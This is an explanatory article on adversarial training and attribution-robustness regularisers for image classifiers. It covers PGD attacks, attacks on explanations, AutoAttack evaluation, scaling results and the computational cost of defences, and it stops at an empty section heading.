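# Adversarial training and attribution-robustness regularisers: how each defends against input perturbations, and what each costs

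## What can a small change to an input break, and how is the damage measured?

Adversarial training and attribution regularisation both train a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its input do less harm. Adversarial training protects the network's prediction, while attribution regularisation protects the explanation of that prediction, usually a map of the pixels that mattered most. Researchers developed both methods mainly on image classifiers, which are also the source of nearly all the direct evidence about them.

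An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Someone with access to the network can therefore keep the weights fixed and use this gradient to change the picture so that the loss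 increases.

An adversarial example is an input with a slight, deliberate change that makes the model misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changing each test image by a single step in the direction that increases the model's loss cut the accuracy to 6.4%.

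### How small is small?

Most of this research measures a change by its infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits that norm, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

On colour images, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the usual budget is 8/255 of that range, about 3%. Mądry and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used almost the same budget, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the norm because two images a small distance apart look identical to the eye. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

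MNIST allows a much larger budget, 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, because its digits are close to pure white strokes on pure black. If an attacker raises the background to 0.3 and lowers the stroke to 0.7, a person can still read the digit. But Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

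These values are conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the CIFAR-10 value, 8/255, is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that a standard attack produces at that budget. The objection matters when deciding whether to deploy a defence, but less when comparing defences, because most published CIFAR-10 accuracies were measured at 8/255 and cannot be compared with accuracies measured at other budgets.

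### Flipping the label

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from optimisation. Here the attack climbs.) Write L for the loss, θ for the weights, y for the correct label and α for the step size. One step takes the current picture $x^t$ to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient gives the uphill direction for each pixel. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

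Mądry and colleagues began each attack at a random point inside the allowed range. They took 7 steps of size 2 when training on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST. The 6.4% figure comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

### Explaining a prediction with Integrated Gradients

An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. The gradient can fail badly as this score, though it is the obvious choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

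Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients all along the straight line between two inputs. For a function F, a starting point a and an end point b, the attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(a,b) = (b_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(a + t(b-a))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m segments:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(a,b) \approx (b_i - a_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\left(a + \tfrac{k}{m}(b-a)\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

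Take two features and let F = x₁x₂ + x₁, with a = (0, 0) and b = (2, 3). F rises from 0 to 8. The gradient for x₁ is x₂ + 1, which averages 2.5 along the line, and x₁ moved by 2, so its attribution is 5. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ moved by 3, so its attribution is 3. The two add up to 8, exactly the change in F. This property is completeness, and it holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere:

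$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(a,b) = F(b) - F(a)$$

The sum over segments only approximates the integral. In the example, two segments give a total of 11, twenty give 8.3 and a hundred give 8.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 segments usually come within 5% on real networks. They advise checking the total against the actual change in output.

The path normally starts at a neutral baseline such as an all-black image. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead runs it from a picture x to a perturbed neighbour x′ and uses the loss as the function F. By completeness, the pixels' attributions then add up to L(x′) − L(x), the extra loss that the perturbation causes.

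Even a perfectly stable explanation can be one of several reasonable ones, because attribution methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit differently among features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while a rival method from economics gives each feature half. Both attributions sum to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference between them is somewhat subjective. Such disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

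### Scrambling the explanation

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the explanation of a prediction instead of the prediction itself. They worried about a doctor who uses an attribution map of a pathology slide to decide where to take a biopsy. An imperceptible change to the slide could leave the diagnosis the same but highlight a different region, and an accurate classifier would not prevent this.

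With I(x) for the attribution map of picture x and D for some measure of how different two maps are, the attribution attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\left(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\ \text{ and an unchanged predicted class}$$

The procedure resembles PGD with D in place of the loss. At each step, the attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases D, then clips the picture back into the budget. Among the pictures produced that keep the original label, it returns the one whose map has changed most. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several versions of D. The top-k version reduces the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre version moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted version increases the importance of a region the attacker chooses. In one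 targeted example, the network still correctly classified a picture as a trailer truck, but the map shifted to a cloud above the truck.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which makes the output piecewise linear in the input. Within each piece the gradient is constant, so the gradient of the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The attack therefore used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to compute its steps. The resulting images worked against the original ReLU network.

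They ran the attack for 300 steps on each of 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures and found all the attribution methods they tested to be vulnerable, IG the least. Random noise of plus or minus 8 on each pixel was enough to leave less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels still in the top 1,000, so some of the instability that these tests measure doesn't depend on an attacker.

A small perturbation can change a gradient attribution because of the network's curvature. If S is the score of the predicted class and H its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input), a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere, but a sharply curved network can have a very different gradient a short distance away. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of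 Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, still start from this account and describe gradient attributions as open to imperceptible manipulation.

In a very simple model, the direction that most disturbs the explanation is also the direction that most disturbs the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the two directions can differ in deeper networks, which is why an attack can badly damage one output and leave the other intact. They argued that the network is fragile, not the attribution method, because a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image. If they are right, the problem should be addressed in training.

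### Scoring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with no attack. Adversarial accuracy (or robust accuracy) is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget, and the figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are reported.

The simplest measure of damage to an explanation is top-k intersection, the share of the k most important features before the attack that remain in the top k afterwards. Chen and colleagues set k to 100 for their smaller images and 1,000 for a set of flower photographs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share about 13% of their top 100 by chance.

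Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking. Take every pair of features and check whether the two come in the same order before and after. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula, with C for the number of pairs that keep their order, D for the number that swap and d for the number of features:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Four features form six pairs. If only the top two features swap, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which Ghorbani and colleagues had used, gives 0.8 for the same swap. Chen and colleagues dropped Spearman's correlation because on two of their datasets it stayed high for maps that looked clearly different. They also scored only the test images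 that the model classifies correctly.

The two measures can rank datasets in opposite orders. In Chen and colleagues' tests of undefended networks, MNIST kept 46.6% of its top pixels under attack but had a tau of only 0.18, while the flower photographs kept 8.1% but had a tau of 0.50. It makes sense to compare defences on one dataset, but mostly not to compare results across datasets.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual tests mix up the stability of the attribution method with the robustness of the model. It proposes comparing explanations only between inputs to which the network gives nearly the same score, which is stricter than requiring the same label. This is sensible for ranking attribution methods on a fixed model. The older scores are better for finding which training method yields the steadier model, because that comparison needs to include the model's contribution.

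### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Adversarial accuracy counts every failed attack as a success for the defence, so it is an upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack. For example, one CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

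The gap becomes very large when a defence masks its gradients, so that they no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples that still exist. For example, a defence might round each pixel to a few coarse levels before classifying. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress. An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual in the forward pass and treating rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

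Masking also happens by accident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient on correctly classified pictures rounds to 0. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the network beat attacks with it, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail to bring accuracy to zero.

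Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a test that leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, climbing the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss made of ratios between logits, which rescaling cannot flatten;
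- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks succeed on different pictures. One defence had accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% against the four attacks separately, and 18.50% when each picture had to withstand all of them.

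Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models whose defences don't use randomness, and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The largest gap between attacks was on a CIFAR-10 model, which had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

AutoAttack began as a proposed minimum test for new defences and soon became the standard one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on it and invited anyone to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence where AutoAttack appears to overestimate its robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) still described AutoAttack as widely accepted and used its results for 186 robust models.

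Explanation scores such as top-k intersection, like adversarial accuracy, give only an upper limit on robustness. Chen and colleagues measured attribution robustness only with the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which needs useful second derivatives. ReLU networks don't provide these, so without the softplus substitution, masking would have made a fragile network look stable.

### Counting the computation

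Training compute can be measured in passes, where a pass is one forward or one backward run through the network. An ordinary training step takes two passes, forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step also takes a forward and a backward pass, so an attack of K steps adds 2K passes before the weights are updated. An IG attribution with m segments needs m gradients, or 2m passes.

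Penalising unstable attributions during training requires further computation. Training must calculate how the attribution changes as the weights change, and because the attribution already consists of gradients, this means differentiating a gradient. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique for this, double backpropagation, in 1992. The program runs the network forward, runs backward to the input, records that backward run as if it were more layers of the network, and then differentiates through all of it. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that training with an explicit penalty on input curvature often takes four times as long as ordinary training. Chen and colleagues suspected a second problem, that second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks.

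### Two places to defend

Output-focused defences train the model to keep its loss or prediction stable under attack. The main one is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst input within the budget around each training example. Explanation-focused defences instead stabilise the attributions or the input gradients. For example, IG-Norm, the regulariser of Chen and colleagues, penalises the largest sum of absolute attributions that a perturbation within the budget can produce.

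By completeness, the IG attributions of the loss between an image and its perturbed version sum to the change in loss, so if every attribution is small, the loss cannot have changed much. But the loss can stay the same even when attributions are large, as when a perturbation adds 5 to the loss through one pixel and removes 5 through another.

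## How does min-max adversarial training work, and how much does it protect?

Adversarial training swaps each training image for the most damaging version an attacker could make of it, then trains on that version as usual. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a single optimisation problem. With 𝒟 for the distribution of labelled images, it reads

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

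The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. The statistician Abraham Wald was already studying problems of this form around 1940.

If the inner maximum, the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on an image, is low enough, no such perturbation can make the network misclassify that image. For cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) is low enough, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. But PGD can miss the highest loss, so resisting PGD during training is evidence that a network is robust but doesn't prove it.

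One training step on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift every pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the seven-step PGD attack on each image from there.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

The program then discards the perturbed images. The next time an image is used, its attack starts from a new random point and runs against the updated weights, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within one step. The attack accounts for most of the computation.

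### Why the update works, and when it might not

Step 3 treats the perturbed images as fixed. This looks like a mistake, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result from optimisation, gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. If g is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

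$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its loss is g = θδ − δ²/2, where the perturbation δ can be anything from −10 to 10. At θ = 3 the worst perturbation is δ = 3, which gives a loss of 4.5. With δ held fixed, the slope of g in θ is δ, which is 3 here. The worst loss as a function of θ is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 3 is also 3. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so although the worst perturbation changes with θ, a small change in it makes no first-order difference to the loss.

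The same example shows how an approximate maximum can impair training. If the attack stops at δ = 1, the slope is 1 and the update moves in the right direction but not far enough. At δ = 0, the slope is zero and training stalls, although the worst loss is still 4.5. At δ = −1, the update moves in the wrong direction and increases the worst loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general form of the theorem for networks with kinks, such as those with ReLU, and states that this form also needs a true maximiser. A point mistaken for a maximiser can produce a zero update there too.

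Mądry and colleagues knew that their networks did not meet the theorem's conditions. They dismissed the points where the loss isn't differentiable because training will almost never land exactly on one. Their argument for using an approximate maximum was weaker. A local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least reduces the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, but the loss on a worse example elsewhere may still rise.

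Even when an attack finds the worst perturbation, training on it can raise the worst-case loss if another perturbation is equally bad. Suppose a network has weights a and b, one perturbation gives the loss a + 2b, another gives a − 2b, and b is currently 0. The gradient for the first perturbation is (1, 2). A step of 0.1 against it lowers a by 0.1 and b by 0.2, which cuts the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 against that lowers both losses by 0.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a paper on text classifiers, describes this failure and a 2023 remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, which collects several adversarial examples for the same inputs and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

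In practice, these gaps seem to matter little. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD replaces the exact maximum, but still reports good robustness against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### The original evidence

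The method depends on PGD reliably finding perturbations with close to the highest possible loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

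The conjecture has held up well on CIFAR-10. The RobustBench entry for their method is a network with nearly the same clean accuracy as their own model. It scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, not far below the 45.8% their model scored against PGD.

Training on a weak attack gives no protection. Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10, the wide one with ten times as many filters per layer, using clean, FGSM or PGD images. All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255.

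| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which showed that the training had gone wrong. A single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. With smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often close to linear around each image. In that case, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

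The table also shows that widening the PGD-trained network added 7.9 percentage points to its clean accuracy but only 2.1 to its accuracy under attack. On MNIST, the smallest networks became accurate with ordinary training, but with PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD training needs larger networks because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each training image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

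A larger MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, it kept 93.2% against one run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% against the best of 20 runs of 100 steps each. Restarts alone accounted for nearly three points of the drop, so losses don't cluster tightly enough across runs for one run to be a sufficient test.

This network was small enough to inspect, and only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything. Each set pixels below a threshold to zero, so a faint change to a black background never reached the rest of the network. When Mądry and colleagues built such features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image.

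Attackers without access to the network do much worse. On CIFAR-10, the wide network was 64.2% accurate on PGD images made using an independently trained copy and 86.0% accurate, barely below its clean accuracy, on those made using an ordinarily trained copy.

### What raised the figures

The first well-known change was to the loss. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

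$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here f gives the class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss on the clean image is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 5 the total is about 1.24. Mądry and colleagues' objective includes only the loss on the attacked image, which is 0.51.

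Raising β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy, but beyond a certain value it stops improving robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues tried values from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and dropped to 70.69% by β = 6.

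On RobustBench, the TRADES entry has 53.08% robust accuracy, 9 points more than Mądry and colleagues' entry with the same architecture. But much of that gain may have little to do with the loss. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Early stopping avoids the decline. In one common version, the experimenter holds back 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40 PGD steps after every pass through the data, and keeps the weights that scored best. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the 2020 paper on this problem, has a leaderboard entry with 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly more than TRADES, though with a wider network.

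More training images attack overfitting at its source, and they have done more for the scores than either change. The images come from diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. The generator learns from the same CIFAR-10 training photographs, so RobustBench does not count its output as extra data. The leaderboard has four entries that used the same large network, WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers deep and 16 times the standard width), with different amounts of generated data:

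| Generated images | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole 13.6-point rise. Wu and colleagues changed only the mix of real and generated images. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy under this attack was 56.9% after training on real images alone and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for a WideResNet. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues also trained without early stopping.

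Larger networks helped less. One 2021 method on the leaderboard trained networks of three sizes on 100 million generated images. It scored 58.50% with a small ResNet, 63.38% with a WideResNet of 36 million weights and 66.10% with a WideResNet of 266 million. The last increase made the network about seven times larger and raised the score by 2.7 points.

### How far can scale go?

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million generated images. They measured training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute. Accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%.

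That forecast depends on the training recipe used to produce it. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%, and when the team copied a published setup that had scored 63.58%, they got 59.92%. They also never used more than a million generated images, although they found that accuracy grew faster with compute when generated data was included.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let the data grow too. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For a perfect generator, the law they fitted for the loss under attack is

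$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what remains however large they get, and worse generators increase it.

The law implied that network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the record holder had reached 70.69% with 267 million weights. A bigger run, with 300 million distinct generated images and more than 10²¹ FLOPs, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

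But the constant E means that accuracy levels off, at about 90% even with perfect generated data. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The exact ceiling is very uncertain, because the estimate extrapolates the curve nearly nine powers of ten beyond the largest run and relies on one family of architectures. There is much better evidence that scaling this recipe brings slow progress, since both studies found this within the range they measured.

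Results on ImageNet are more hopeful. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. The pictures had no class labels, so the model was trained to match each one to its caption, and the attack was designed to break that match. With about 12 times the compute of the previous best model, it reached 71.0% robust accuracy, up from 59.6%.

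Their smaller runs suggest why. When they trained only on the 1.3 million standard ImageNet pictures, switching to a network with about three times the compute added 0.2 points. With ten times as many pictures, a similar switch added 2.2 points, and they saw no sign of saturation with a billion pictures. The CIFAR-10 studies may have lacked enough varied real data, although neither study tested that directly.

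### When the attack changes the picture for people too

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether their predicted 90% ceiling came from the test itself. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. They showed the attacked versions of these images to three people and to the language model GPT-4. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, about a quarter lower than on the clean versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

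The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had produced something like a different animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The close match between 90.46% and the ceiling is suggestive at best, because all three people belonged to the research team and the 90.46% assumes they would have made no mistakes on the remaining images. Still, the finding undermines the usual reason for measuring perturbations by their largest pixel change, which is that images within the budget look the same to a person. Some images changed within a budget of 8/255 look different to a person when the pictures are this small and only meaningful changes can fool the network.

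Adversarially robust networks do not necessarily categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 generated images that pairs of robust ImageNet models labelled differently, such as one that one model labelled a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each model's label matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched it about 86% of the time.

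The two models' scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear. The models always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each answer and their average had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 robust models that had played no part in making the images. These models share part of human judgement, but they agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, clearly below the 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

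### The records in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first that June. The second-placed entry had scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It uses the same network but adds MeanSparse after training, an operation that suppresses small deviations in the network's internal features. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a usable one cut the score to 73.10%, below the network's score without MeanSparse.

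The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 74.97% under AutoAttack, comes from outside the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues measured it, along with 95.76% clean accuracy, after training a large vision transformer on generated images for 10,000 epochs.

For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel gave 62.12% as the leaderboard's best score in July 2026, for a model that also uses MeanSparse. That score may be too high. On RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, MeanSparse also lost its lead when a stronger attack lowered its score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Either way, the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images is well above 62.12%. Their model had 83.9% clean accuracy.

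### What the protection costs, and where it stops

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy to adversarial training, which is typical. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. When only exact matches are counted, the average losses are 7.9, 8.5 and 14.0 points, respectively.

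The newest robust models lose less clean accuracy, but they are still less accurate than the best ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, or about 13 errors per 200 clean images instead of one. On ImageNet, the ten most robust averaged 77.94%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. These differences reflect architecture and data as well as adversarial training, but anyone who deploys a robust model instead of the best ordinary one accepts the full loss in accuracy.

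The protection is also strongest against the kind of perturbation used in training. An attacker might limit the sum of all the pixel changes (the 1-norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the 2-norm) instead of the largest single change. Wang and colleagues ran such attacks on ImageNet models whose training had limited only the largest change:

| Model | Largest change ≤ 4/255 | 2-norm ≤ 2 | 1-norm ≤ 75 |
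|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' billion-weight model | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The 1-norm attack does the most damage because it can concentrate its changes on a few values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A total change of 75 is enough to switch 75 of them from fully dark to fully bright, whereas the training attack could move each value by less than 2%. The three budgets are not equally severe, so the columns don't measure exactly how much robustness carries over. The rows can still be compared, and the largest model did far better than the others on attacks it wasn't trained on. It lost almost no accuracy under the 2-norm attack, but misclassified more than half of the pictures under the 1-norm attack.

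Larger perturbations of the same kind can also defeat the defence. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that the network had learned to threshold its input, which removes only changes too small to cross the threshold.

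## Why is adversarial training expensive, and how far has the cost been cut?

Adversarial training is expensive because it attacks every training image afresh at every update. An ordinary update takes two passes through the network and each PGD step adds two more, so an update that uses a K-step attack takes

$$2K + 2 = 2(K+1)$$

passes, or K + 1 times the ordinary number. An attack of 3 steps brings the count to 8 passes. The 7 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 bring it to 16, and their 40 steps on MNIST bring it to 82.

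Measured training times are fairly close to this estimate. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with 7 PGD steps. This is 6.9 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from counting passes. The difference may arise because the count treats all passes as equal, while an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. On ImageNet, the extra computation made the method impractical for most groups. Shafahi and colleagues cite one team that trained against 30-step attacks on 128 GPUs, using 31 times the computation of ordinary training.

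### Free adversarial training

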